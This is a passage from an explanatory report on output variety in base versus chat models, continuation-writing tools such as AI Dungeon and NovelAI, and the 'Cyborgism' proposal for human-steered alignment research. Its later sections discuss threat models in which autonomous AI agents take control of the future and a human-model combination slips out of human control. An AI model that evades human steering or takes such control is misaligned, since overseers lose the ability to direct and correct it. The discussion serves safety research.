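They then let the base model write and used the trained model's top token only where the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Over 120 problems, the base model averaged 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough alone to raise its score to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made the results worse, so the timing of such words matters.

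The combination also kept more of the base model's range than the trained model did. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. For this pair of models, most of what training added was a small number of well-placed decisions, and the gain did not require a loss of variety.

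### Recovering variety from a chat model

Someone with only a chat model can recover part of its range by changing the request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text when they rate answers. A short calculation shows how strong the effect could be. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. If r is the rating of a text, p its original probability and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives the text a probability proportional to

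$$p\,e^{r/\beta}$$

Now suppose that two texts are equally good, but raters add a bonus of a × ln p for familiarity. The probability becomes proportional to

$$p^{\,1+a/\beta}$$

If a is three times β, the exponent is 4, the same as in Karan and Du's method. In the ship example, that exponent would raise "port" from 66.5% to 98.2% and cut "fog" from 9% to 0.03%, although raters considered all three continuations equally good.

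Verbalized sampling means prompting a model to write out a range of answers instead of just one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then picks from the list. A collapsed model asked for one joke returns the most typical joke. When asked for five, it returns the most typical list, which contains five different jokes, so the same tendency produces some variety.

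The stated probabilities may contribute little to the effect of verbalized sampling, and asking for a list seems to be the useful part. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request to generate all the answers to simple questions. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request had covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling 77.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

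Other methods change how the model reaches an answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in several languages makes its outputs more varied and helps them cover more cultural knowledge and values. Developers can also train for variety. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) teaches a model to associate special tokens with different kinds of answer, so that changing the token changes the approach. *PRISM* (2026) prepares a model before reinforcement learning so that its attempts at mathematics and programming problems stay varied during training. These methods suggest that a chat model doesn't have to have a narrow range, but users can't add them to a commercial model.

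### Where base models keep an advantage

Chat models have a large lead in quality. In the Olmo 3 tests, stories from the fully post-trained models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The base model's stories were more varied, with the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in a set of 16, against about 2.6 for the post-trained models. The chat model is the better choice for someone who wants one coherent story. The comparison is less decisive for someone who would select from the 16, because the judge was a language model and it compared individual stories, not the best of each set. Karouzos and colleagues also ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower setting probably made the base model's stories less varied than they could have been.

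When a question has one right answer, variety alone doesn't make up for weak answers, so a base model's range is of little use to a researcher checking a calculation. On school-level mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points, to about 80%. Olmo 3 Think scored 93% on the first attempt, and the same method improved its score by only 0.4 points.

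Base models have the clearest advantage when a user wants separate continuations of the same unfinished text that differ in substance. A list prompt works well for names, jokes or possible objections, but it is awkward for getting eight different next pages of an essay, because the model writes each page with the earlier ones in its context. A base model can produce the pages independently, and its token probabilities show more directly where the text could go in a different direction. The mixing experiments suggest that such a user can avoid some of the base model's loss of quality. However, both mixing methods need token probabilities from a base model and its trained version at every step, so they work only where the developer has made the probabilities from both models available.

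## Continuation-based writing in experiments and commercial tools

In a chat window, the document and the conversation about it are separate. The writer describes what they want, the model returns a whole passage, and the writer asks for changes or copies the passage into a draft. In a continuation editor, the draft itself is the prompt. The writer can stop anywhere and ask the model for the next few words or sentences, which go straight into the text. They can keep the addition, shorten it, rewrite it or ask for another.

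If a writer types "The ferry had stopped running in October, so", a continuation editor might offer "the letters came by plane" and "nobody saw the fire until morning". The writer can judge each in a second and loses nothing by rejecting both. A chatbot asked for help with the same sentence may return a new paragraph, which the writer has to compare with their own to see what changed.

### A record of writing with base GPT-3

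*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) records 1,445 writing sessions in which 63 people worked with GPT-3. The researchers used the base model davinci without further training. When a writer pressed the tab key, up to five one-sentence suggestions appeared. The writers produced 830 stories and 615 argumentative essays. The essay topics came from lists of questions in *The New York Times*, and the researchers added "In my opinion," to the end of each topic so that GPT-3 would begin an answer instead of continuing the questions.

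On average, writers requested suggestions 12 times per session, accepted one 72% of the time and wrote 73% of the final text themselves. The high acceptance rate partly reflects who took part, because Lee and colleagues told people who preferred to write alone not to apply and turned away applicants who ignored the suggestions in a trial round.

To find ideas that came from the model, they counted accepted suggestions that introduced a new name. In stories, 13% of accepted suggestions did, and writers reused 20% of those names. In one story, GPT-3 introduced a "Dr. John", and the writer built the next part of the plot around his holiday. The count misses ideas that don't involve a name, so it is only a lower bound on the model's influence.

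Temperature affected how much choice the writers had. When one story began with a pig who builds a house out of depleted uranium, most of the suggestions at a low temperature had him building a little hut or shed next to it. In stories, 15% of accepted suggestions introduced new names at high temperatures and 10% did at low ones, but writers were about equally likely to reuse the names in either case.

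### Essays written alone, with a base model and with an instruct model

CoAuthor had no comparison group. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) used the same editor for a controlled experiment. The researchers hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience, who wrote 300 short essays on ten topics, such as whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports. In each session, a participant wrote one essay alone, one with davinci and one with text-davinci-003, in random order and on different topics. This gave ten essays per topic in each condition. Both models continued the writer's text at a temperature of 0.9. Participants had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all.

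Writers relied about equally on davinci and text-davinci-003. They accepted suggestions 71% of the time with davinci and 70% with text-davinci-003, and the models supplied 36% and 32% of the characters in the finished essays, respectively.

Padmakumar and He wanted to know whether different people's essays had become more alike. They had another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, reduce each essay to about seven key points. If D is the set of essays on one topic in one condition, an essay's homogenization score is its average similarity to the others:

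$$\hom(d)=\frac{1}{|D|-1}\sum_{d'\in D,\;d'\neq d}\mathrm{sim}(d,d')$$

With ten essays on a topic, each score averages nine comparisons. The similarity measure, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Padmakumar and He also calculated what share of the five-word sequences and key points in each condition were distinct, grouping similar key points under strict and loose rules.

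| Measure | Alone | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays' key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points, strict grouping | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Distinct key points, loose grouping | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | none | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with the instruct model text-davinci-003 were about 8% more similar to one another than essays written without a model. This increase was statistically significant, as was the difference between the text-davinci-003 and davinci essays. Essays written with davinci were about 3% more similar than those written without a model, which was not a significant increase. The phrases people typed themselves were equally varied in all three conditions, so the extra similarity came mainly from text the instruct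 model supplied. Many of the repeated phrases echoed the question, such as "on animal welfare when humans", which occurred 12 times in the text-davinci-003 essays.

The davinci essays fall between the other two groups on every measure of the essays, so a base model may also reduce variety, but by too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The similarity test also has a weakness, because it treats the essays' scores as independent even though each comparison counts towards two of them. A permutation test on distinct key points, which does not depend on those scores, gave the same result. Essay length cannot explain the gap between the models, because longer texts usually repeat more and the davinci essays were slightly longer. However, text-davinci-003 descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of instruction training.

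The writers used both models in the same continuation editor, so the experiment compares two models and cannot show whether continuing a draft is better than chatting about it. The writers also worked differently from janus. They typed about two-thirds of each essay, or roughly 245 words, and their six or seven choices among five suggestions added at most about 16 bits of information, far less than their typing did. A base model's variety should matter more when the person steers mainly by choosing, but these essays cannot show how much. Padmakumar and He also measured variety, not quality, so the davinci essays could have been more varied and still worse.

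### Sameness and ownership with newer assistants

Later experiments with chat models found a similar loss of variety. Doshi and Hauser (2023), in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, gave some writers story ideas from a model. The ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a similar result from Anderson and colleagues, whose participants converged as a group when brainstorming, although each felt more productive. Writers who see only their own work are unlikely to notice this convergence.

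Of these experiments, only CoAuthor and the davinci condition in Padmakumar and He's study tested a true base model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, leaving mixed authorship less studied. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) adds that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes, or checked whether that contribution survives later work by the AI. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment that compares one general assistant with two specialised ones, which could offer a wider range of ideas but might also distract the writer.

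Researchers have more evidence on how an interface affects ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarises experiments in which suggestions reduced ownership, and suggested paragraphs reduced it more than suggested sentences. People also felt more ownership when they worked the suggestions into the text by hand than when software inserted them. In CoAuthor, writers who had typed a larger share of the text reported more ownership. The correlation was 0.3, so the share typed accounts for about 9% of the variation in ownership.

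It is less clear whether editing increases writers' sense of ownership. In CoAuthor, the number of edits had a correlation of only 0.1 with ownership. But CoAuthor estimated editing from deletions and cursor movements, which include many typing corrections and so are a poor measure of deliberate revision. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more accountable when they actively edited suggestions or chose among them.

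In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), participants who received AI coaching on a cover letter rated their ownership of it 0.85 points lower than for an email they had written unaided. Some of this difference may not be due to the coaching, because people may feel less attached to cover letters anyway. Basing the suggestions on a sample of the writer's own work raised ownership ratings by 0.43 points. A base model does some of this personalization automatically, because its prompt is the writer's draft.

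### AI Dungeon as a continuation editor

AI Dungeon brought this kind of writing to a large audience. The Utah company Latitude released the game in December 2019, using GPT-2, and introduced a GPT-3 version in July 2020. Co-founder Nick Walton wrote in the announcement, *Dragon Model Upgrade*, that the first version could almost never form a cohesive story.

Besides actions, players can write dialogue or narration, and they can retry, edit the text or ask the model to keep going. According to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, the prompt combines the visible story with standing instructions, a summary, essential plot facts, a note from the author and any relevant Story Cards. A Story Card might describe a character called Ines as a smuggler who fears water, and the software adds it to the prompt when Ines is mentioned. If the prompt would exceed the model's limit, the software usually leaves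 out the beginning of the story.

Players can also limit which tokens the program samples from. Top K keeps only the K most likely tokens, and top P keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least P. Both settings make nonsense less likely at high temperatures. In the earlier example, where a temperature of 1.9 produced nonsense 78% of the time, setting top K to 11 leaves only the most likely token and the ten reasonable alternatives, and the model chooses one of the alternatives about 20% of the time.

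### The 2021 filter dispute

WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but initially exempted Latitude. In April 2021, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found players prompting the game to write about sexual encounters involving children, and it told Latitude to act. Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content* dates the first trial of a filter to 26 April. Latitude did not announce the trial to players, who first learned of it through error messages.

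The filter also caught innocent text, including a reference to an "8-year-old laptop". Latitude planned to have staff read flagged stories, even private ones, and players were furious. The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within three weeks.

Latitude later gave its account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. The company agreed with the ban on sexual content involving children, but says it had to choose at very short notice between building a filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether. It also feared that OpenAI would shut the game down. Latitude's automated system banned some players by mistake. Others lost their accounts over passages the model had written, because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's base model contained such material. Staff stopped reading private stories in August 2021.

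OpenAI had a strong reason to intervene, and Latitude was responsible for the poor filter. But because Latitude had only one supplier, it could not refuse the new rules or take the time to apply them well, and within days they affected what people could write in private drafts. By the end of 2021, Latitude had moved to a model from AI21 Labs, partly because of cost. In a CNBC interview that Newsio republished, Walton estimated that Latitude had spent nearly $200,000 a month at its peak that year on OpenAI's software and Amazon's servers, and described AI21's model as cheaper.

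### NovelAI and Sudowrite

NovelAI appeared as an alternative during the dispute. Its Discord server gained more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the company had a test version. NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-weight model, so OpenAI would have no control over what NovelAI's customers wrote.

NovelAI's *Models* shows how the product changed after its launch in June 2021. NovelAI first adapted open models with 2.7 billion to 20 billion parameters, then trained the 13-billion-parameter Kayra from scratch in 2023. It built Erato, released in September 2024, on the base version of Llama 3 70B. In autumn 2025, it added GLM-4.6, an instruct model with 355 billion parameters. Its current flagship, Xialong, is a version of GLM-4.6 that NovelAI trained further on stories and released in March 2026.

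NovelAI advertises that Xialong gives genuinely different results on retries, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, but offers no measurements. Since Xialong started from an instruct model, any extra variety would have to come from the later training on stories.

The editor keeps several features of base-model prompting. Writers can begin with a line giving the author, title, tags and genre, which frames the story much as an opening paragraph framed documents for GPT-3. The Lorebook works like AI Dungeon's Story Cards. With Xialong, the story in the prompt can grow to 36,864 tokens before the software cuts it back to 28,672. NovelAI says this keeps generation fast, probably because the start of the prompt stays the same between cuts, so the system can reuse earlier computations. If each contribution were 150 tokens, the software would drop old text about once every 55 contributions.

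NovelAI's *Subscription* lists plans at $10, $15 and $25 a month, all with unlimited text generation. Only the most expensive includes Xialong and Erato.

Sudowrite, an editor for fiction writers, began with GPT-3 and later added other companies' chat models and its own fiction model, Muse. Its Write tool extends the draft, either automatically or with the writer's guidance, and its Draft tool writes longer passages from planned scenes. A Story Bible stores characters and background. In its launch notice for Muse, Sudowrite describes a system of several AI agents that analyse the story, make a plan and revise the chapter. The writer can still edit the text, but the system makes many decisions before any of it appears.

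Wyse's *Sudowrite pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* lists monthly prices of $19, $29 and $59 in April 2026, or $10, $22 and $44 with annual billing. Each plan includes a fixed number of credits, so writers pay for text they reject, whereas NovelAI doesn't charge for extra versions. Sudowrite estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses about 6,000 credits per 1,000 words, or 480,000 for an 80,000-word novel. If a writer generates four versions of each passage and keeps one, the novel takes 1.92 million credits, almost two months of the $29 plan's allowance.

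### The move to chat models

By 2026, all three products offered models that had started as chat models. The table shows examples from AI Dungeon in June and NovelAI in November, along with the models Sudowrite listed most recently.

| Product | Started from a base model | Started from a chat or instruct model | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Muse, Wayfarer Small 2 | Harbinger, Hearthfire, Nova, Wayfarer Large, Equinox, Gemma 31B | free, or $9.99 to $49.99 |
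| NovelAI | Kayra, Erato | GLM-4.6, Xialong | $10 to $25 |
| Sudowrite | none identified | Claude and DeepSeek models | $19 to $59 |

AI Dungeon's Muse is unrelated to Sudowrite's Muse. AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* explains that its developers trained Muse on stories generated by other models and then on preferences between outputs, so it has had a lot of post-training, although it started as a base model. The same guide calls Gemma 31B a "base Google model", by which it means that Latitude has not adapted it, though Google had already trained that version to follow instructions. AI Dungeon's subscription prices come from App Pricing Lab, which recorded them in April 2026.

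NovelAI is the clearest example of a product that still runs partly on continuation models. Sudowrite has largely moved to chat models and planning systems, and AI Dungeon offers a mixture. Some chat-derived models need instructions to continue text. For example, AI Dungeon advises players to add "Now write what would happen if the text didn't stop." to make a model called Madness finish an interrupted sentence.

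### What the demand is for

The available user figures are better evidence of curiosity than of regular use. AI Dungeon had more than a million players within six weeks of its launch, and OpenAI's website reported over 20,000 players a day in 2021. AppGoblin's page for *Voyage*, Latitude's newer game, carries a description that claims over 20 million downloads of AI Dungeon, but that total includes everyone who tried it once. NovelAI's subscriptions also include image generation, so even a full customer count would not show how many people pay to write.

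Some people use these tools heavily. One AI Dungeon player told WIRED they had written more than a million words with it, including poetry and parodies. Another player analysed 188,000 adventures exposed by a security flaw and found words suggesting explicit sexual content in 31% of them. For many customers, privacy and permissive rules were probably as important as close control over the text. Walton also discovered marketers using the game to write promotional copy, which suggests some people wanted a flexible text generator and didn't care about the adventure.

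Some people will pay for products that let them steer a text a few sentences at a time, even when chatbots can write the whole thing. This is weak evidence that the method works for research, where a continuation has to be correct as well as enjoyable. Subscriptions and downloads don't measure how often the method helps produce correct text.

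## The case for cyborgism as a way to speed up alignment research

*Cyborgism* claims that this way of working with base models could help researchers solve the alignment problem, a more ambitious use than fiction, where a continuation only has to read well. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which language models would take over more and more alignment research while people mostly supervised. Dupuis and janus wanted an alternative that took the risks of such a plan seriously. They expected that powerful autonomous agents would eventually take control of the future away from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before then, without making it happen sooner.

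### Why not build a research assistant

The first cars were carriages with an engine in place of the horse. Dupuis and janus thought that people who wanted to automate research were making a similar mistake, looking for jobs in the existing process that a machine could take over. Base models are bad at such jobs because they lack four things that a human assistant has:

- Goal-directedness: an agent pushed off course will try to get back to its goal, but a base model just continues from wherever the text has gone.
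- Long-term coherence: a base model loses the thread of a long document and builds on its own mistakes.
- Grounding in reality: everything a base model has to go on about the present situation must be in the prompt, including today's date.
- Robustness: the quality of the output varies widely, and errors add up as the text becomes less like anything in the training data.

A developer who wants an assistant has to fix all four weaknesses. But the essay uses "powerful agent" to mean just such an AI system, one that pursues a goal over a long period, keeps track of the real world and rarely makes mistakes. On this view, each fix brings developers closer to building a dangerous system.

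Dupuis and janus also argued that researchers who wait for good assistants may have very little time to use them safely. In their view, an assistant whose flaws are partly fixed is useful only for narrow tasks, and one good enough to transform alignment research is probably close to being an existential threat.

The argument is strongest for goal-directedness. A model that can read a longer prompt will keep a long document more coherent without gaining any goals, and a user can ground it by pasting in the date and the latest papers. According to the essay, cyborgism should become more useful as models become more capable, and more capable models are usually more coherent and reliable. So its objection can't cover every improvement on the list, only those that make a model choose its outputs for their effects.

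The essay also says that OpenAI had to stop its models from producing objectionable text because it feared bad headlines, a concern that a researcher working in private needn't share. One reader replied that a model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when it isn't playing a role has probably learned something false about the world. A researcher who avoids post-training keeps such errors along with the variety of a base model's output, and has to catch them by hand.

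### Why genies and oracles do not help

Readers who accept that agents are dangerous might still want something more obedient than a base model. *Cyborgism* borrows three categories from Scott Alexander: agents, genies and oracles. An agent asked to stop global warming pursues that goal without further instructions. A genie carries out a single order, such as writing an angry letter to the coal industry, then waits for the next one. An oracle explains how best to stop global warming and leaves any action to the person who asked.

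Dupuis and janus argued that building either a genie or an oracle would require solving most of the problems of building an agent. They left open whether genies or oracles would be safe to use. A genie needs all of an agent's skills to carry out an order well, and differs mainly in stopping afterwards. An oracle has to aim at the correct answer, since correct answers are only a small part of what can follow a question in a document. It also has to break hard questions into parts without losing track, know the current facts and avoid mistakes.

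This objection applies to the research, not to the finished product. It matters less if agent developers will make the same repairs anyway, because one more group working on oracles would change little.

### What it means for the human to steer

Instead of repairing the base model, Dupuis and janus proposed that a person supply what it lacks. The person has the goal, remembers where the argument is heading, knows what the world is like and throws out the bad continuations. With that help, the four weaknesses become useful:

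- A model without a goal doesn't resist being led in a new direction, and a small change to the text can open up a very different line of thought.
- A model with no memory beyond the prompt can look at a problem afresh, while a researcher who has spent a month on it may be stuck in one way of thinking.
- A model with no fixed situation can take on many roles and reason from assumptions that its user knows to be false.
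- A model with uneven output sometimes produces something much better than its average.

The essay reverses the usual roles by casting researchers as assistants to the model, which it likens to an erratic genius who needs to be kept on task. The model also has very broad knowledge, can write many versions in parallel and can do tedious work without getting bored. A user can save a prompt that worked well and return to it exactly, which nobody can do with a productive state of mind.

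The word "cyborg" refers to a particular way of dividing control between a researcher and an AI. Dupuis and janus describe thinking as a journey made up of many small movements. An agent's preferences change its course at critical points, and although each change has little effect, together they lead to a destination the agent wants. When a researcher delegates work to an AI agent, that agent's preferences also influence the journey, and they are hidden inside a neural network.

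In a cyborg, the model extends the text but only the person's preferences guide where it goes, so "the human is the only one steering". Someone who approves an AI agent's finished report may have the final say without steering in this sense, because the agent made all the choices that led to the report.

The essay compares prompting to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys the laws of physics, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will end up. A skilled user therefore needs to predict roughly where a continuation will go and intervene before it goes too far.

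### The two-part plan and the neocortex prosthesis

The plan has two parts. The first is to build more tools like Loom, which give people fine control over a model without changing it into something else. Dupuis and janus suggested showing users more of what happens inside the model. For example, a display could show how early in the network's computation a prediction settled, which might indicate how easy the prediction was. It could also show whether the model was drawing on distant parts of the text or only the last few sentences. A smaller model could generate continuations in advance to show which kinds were likely.

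The second part is to train alignment researchers to use these tools until they have a good sense of how the model behaves. Cyborgism therefore spreads more slowly than a chatbot, since new users have to practise before they get much out of the tools.

The longer-term vision is a "neocortex prosthesis", an external extension of the part of the brain involved in reasoning and language. It rests on the idea that the brain also learns a predictive model of the world, which people use when they imagine a friend's advice or picture how a plan might fail. The essay lists five steps:

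1. People learn to use GPT as they use their own imagination.
2. Better software makes this faster and easier.
3. Developers adapt models to individual users, with data from their sessions.
4. Users share their personal models, as a way of connecting their minds.
5. Hardware such as brain-activity sensors and eye trackers gives the model more information than typed text.

The essay calls these steps extremely speculative, and its writer admits to having no background in neuroscience when making claims about the brain. The near-term plan needs only the first two steps, which would make sense even if the theory of the brain were wrong.

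### Developing an idea in a simulated comment thread

janus reports using GPT to simulate LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers discuss one another's work. Uses included generating comments on drafts and testing ideas in dialogue with simulated researchers. An invented example shows how this could work.

Suppose a researcher writes a forum post proposing that an AI agent should ask permission before doing anything that would surprise its user, then adds the heading "Comments".

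| Stage | The researcher's contribution | The model's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Writes the post and the user name of a security engineer | None |
| First comment | Reads six versions, rejects five that offer praise or misread the rule, and keeps one | An objection: the agent could begin with a notice listing hundreds of possible actions, so that nothing it did later would count as a surprise |
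| Reply | Adds a second user name and types "Limiting the length of notices won't help, because" | The rest of the sentence: the agent could also change what the user expects through ordinary conversation |
| Repair | Reads eight versions and drops several, including one that turns into a quarrel about consciousness | A suggestion to measure surprise against what the user expected before talking to the agent |
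| Check | Leaves the thread, writes the new rule as a definition and finds a case where it fails: a user who learns something during the conversation and has good reason to change their mind | None |

The model produced the objection and the suggested repair. The researcher decided what the thread was for, recognised which comment mattered and discovered that the repair was incomplete. Choosing one of six versions and then one of eight adds at most 5.6 bits, so counting the selections would capture very little of the judgement behind them. The researcher would also have had to do the final check without the model, because a simulated commenter can approve a bad definition as easily as a good one.

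There is little evidence that real sessions go this well. janus says GPT-3 had not been a massive direct help with alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of language models. The essay concedes that much of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal.

### Whether the person controls the combination

One commenter on *Cyborgism* wrote that the most fundamental objection is that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. Control might lie with the person, with the model, or somewhere in between, and the commenter thought that only human control was likely to be safe enough.

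Another commenter thought the combination could develop goals that neither part had on its own, but expected such a failure to be more gradual than one involving an autonomous AI. A system that has to wait for a person can't improve itself at machine speed. People also have longer experience with this kind of problem, because every earlier technology has influenced how its users think.

In the essay, Dupuis and janus acknowledged the gap. They saw a significant risk of building a system in which the human was not the source of agency, and wanted a formal account of agency so that safety would not depend entirely on the good judgement of cyborgism researchers. In a discussion before the essay appeared, a researcher on the project suggested working in short steps as a partial safeguard. Short steps let the person see how a result comes about and correct the process along the way, which an oracle's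 finished answer may not allow.

One enthusiastic reader raised a separate objection, that steering also happens between the person's choices, inside the model's continuations, and concluded that the claim that the human does the steering is false unless qualified. A simulated character can pursue a goal for several paragraphs, and training has already filled the model's text with human values and assumptions. In the comment thread, the model introduced the notices without the researcher asking about them, and they shaped everything that followed.

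Dupuis and janus could answer that a base model influences a text without steering it, since they held that it never makes a prediction less accurate in order to move the text in some direction. The coin-toss test, in which a base model showed no bias towards the tasks its chat version preferred, is a small piece of evidence for this. But their answer applies to the network, not its characters, and a persuasive character can mislead a researcher even if the network has no aims.

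An experiment could partly test whether the researcher or the model controls the direction of the work. Several researchers with different aims would start from the same document and work with the same model. If their finished texts reflected their different aims, this would suggest that the researchers controlled the direction, whereas texts that kept reaching the same conclusion would suggest that the model did. The experiment would not cover researchers whose aims changed during the session.

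### Amdahl's law

Even a person in full control may be too slow. Two readers raised Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much speeding up part of a process can speed up the whole. A third reader illustrated it with a cake, which still takes about 30 minutes to bake even if a hundred people mix the ingredients very quickly.

Suppose a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the overall speedup is

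$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If half the work cannot be sped up, better tools can make the whole job at most twice as fast.

| Share of work the tool speeds up | That share done 3 times faster | That share done 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
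| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

One of the two readers who raised the law would have been very surprised if cyborgism improved the rate of research by even 50%. A tool that tripled the speed of half the work would produce that improvement. But cyborgism also adds work, because somebody has to read the rejected continuations. If that reading takes 10% of the original working time, the upper limit on the speedup in the 50% row falls from 2 to 1.67.

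The same reader concluded that agents would win, because they can remove the human bottleneck. But agents escape Amdahl's law only if they also take over the slow steps. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* makes this point about forecasts of automated AI research, where the least automated step can hold back the rest. Even if an agent writes code a thousand times faster, the research still has to wait if a person must decide which experiment is worth running. Letting the agent make that decision removes the bottleneck, but it also removes the human control that cyborgism was meant to preserve.

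One reply in the comments accepted that agents would eventually outpace people with tools, but argued that nobody knows how far human-steered AI can go before then, so researchers should extend that period as long as they can. In the essay, Dupuis and janus agreed that speeding up existing kinds of work would bring only limited gains, but they hoped that people working with simulators could think in ways that had not been possible before.

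Computer engineers have a version of this reply, called Gustafson's law. When part of a job becomes faster, people often take on a bigger job instead of finishing early. If a researcher still spends half of each day exploring ideas but explores ten times as fast, a day produces as much as 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 days did before. This figure is misleading if the researcher spends the other half judging those ideas, because there would be ten times as many to judge in the same time. The extra exploration helps only when good ideas are easy to recognise, or when a few surprising ones are worth more than a thorough review of everything.

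### Wentworth's doubts about weak AI tools

In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned whether tool-builders were speeding up the right part of the work. He accepted that weak AI tools could help, much as Google search does, and thought they might double progress on the hardest problems or, optimistically, increase it five to ten times. The gain is limited because most of the important thinking still has to pass through the user.

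Wentworth mainly complained that most people who planned to build tools for alignment research had almost no experience with the field's hard problems, and often seemed to be building tools to avoid them. By analogy, Wentworth guessed that a start-up whose founders had never worked in a biology lab would be about ten times less likely to make a really useful lab product, even if it studied its customers carefully.

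The post considers several imagined tools. A program that babbles random ideas is no help, because researchers are not held back by a lack of them. A coding assistant saves some of the hours or days it takes to code an experiment, but working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. A theorem prover can show that a definition fails to give the desired result, but not how close it came. A model trained to suggest definitions will suggest poor ones if the people who chose its training examples couldn't tell good definitions from bad.

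The babbling program is closest to Loom, and some commenters defended it. One argued that people tend to continue in the direction they are already thinking, so a relevant but unexpected paragraph can help them change direction, even if it is wrong. Another argued that a young field with no agreed approach might need stranger ideas. Others replied that an idea has to satisfy many requirements at once, and random guesses almost never will. If an idea must meet 20 independent requirements and a random suggestion has an even chance of meeting each, only about one suggestion in a million will meet them all.

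Choosing paragraph by paragraph can avoid these odds, but only if the researcher can tell at each step whether the text is getting closer. That is hard to judge when defining a concept nobody yet understands, though it is easy for a story's tone. *Cyborgism* also includes an anecdote that fits Wentworth's view. It had become a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, janus would reply that GPT had already suggested it days, weeks or months earlier. janus says this was basically true, which suggests that having the idea on the page was not enough to move the research forward.

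Wentworth advised working on alignment first and building tools later, for a few specific researchers who could give quick feedback. He wanted tools that display what experts keep track of in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through a proof. This fits the cyborgism plan, which also includes a warning that tool builders could waste time on useless tools without close contact with their users. Wentworth thought some of the work at Conjecture addressed the right questions, but he believed the researchers there underestimated the difficulty.

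A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly, and a significant reason for optimism. This supports using AI for alignment, but not specifically using a base model steered by hand. According to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, OpenAI's former Superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Dupuis and janus opposed this kind of delegation.

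How much research people can delegate to AI depends partly on whether they can check the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that researchers can check by experiment or formal proof, and he proposes using a lot of it to help automate conceptual research safely. Cyborgism aims mainly at conceptual research, where human judgement is hardest to replace and to confirm.

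*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) also argues that the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Africa argues that AI can help people brainstorm precise versions of a concern but could not yet judge whether a given version captures the original concern, and in March 2026 expected this to remain true for at least 18 months. This division of labour resembles the simulated comment thread. It also means that a better supply of continuations would barely speed up the slowest part of the work, unless using the tool also improved the researcher's judgement.

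## Whether human-steered tools also speed up capabilities research

A tool that helps alignment researchers think may also help people build more powerful AI. If it brings dangerous autonomous agents closer, it could do more harm than good. *Cyborgism* describes three ways this could happen. Capabilities researchers could adopt the tools, efforts to make a model more useful could make it more agentic, and records of people's choices could become training data for a system that chooses without them.

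### Tools that both fields can use

Dupuis and janus worried most that capabilities researchers would adopt the tools. They hoped that alignment research would gain more, because it is wordier and more philosophical and often gets little feedback from reality, while capabilities research relies on experiments, mathematics and quick trial and error. An interface for developing arguments in prose should therefore help alignment research more.

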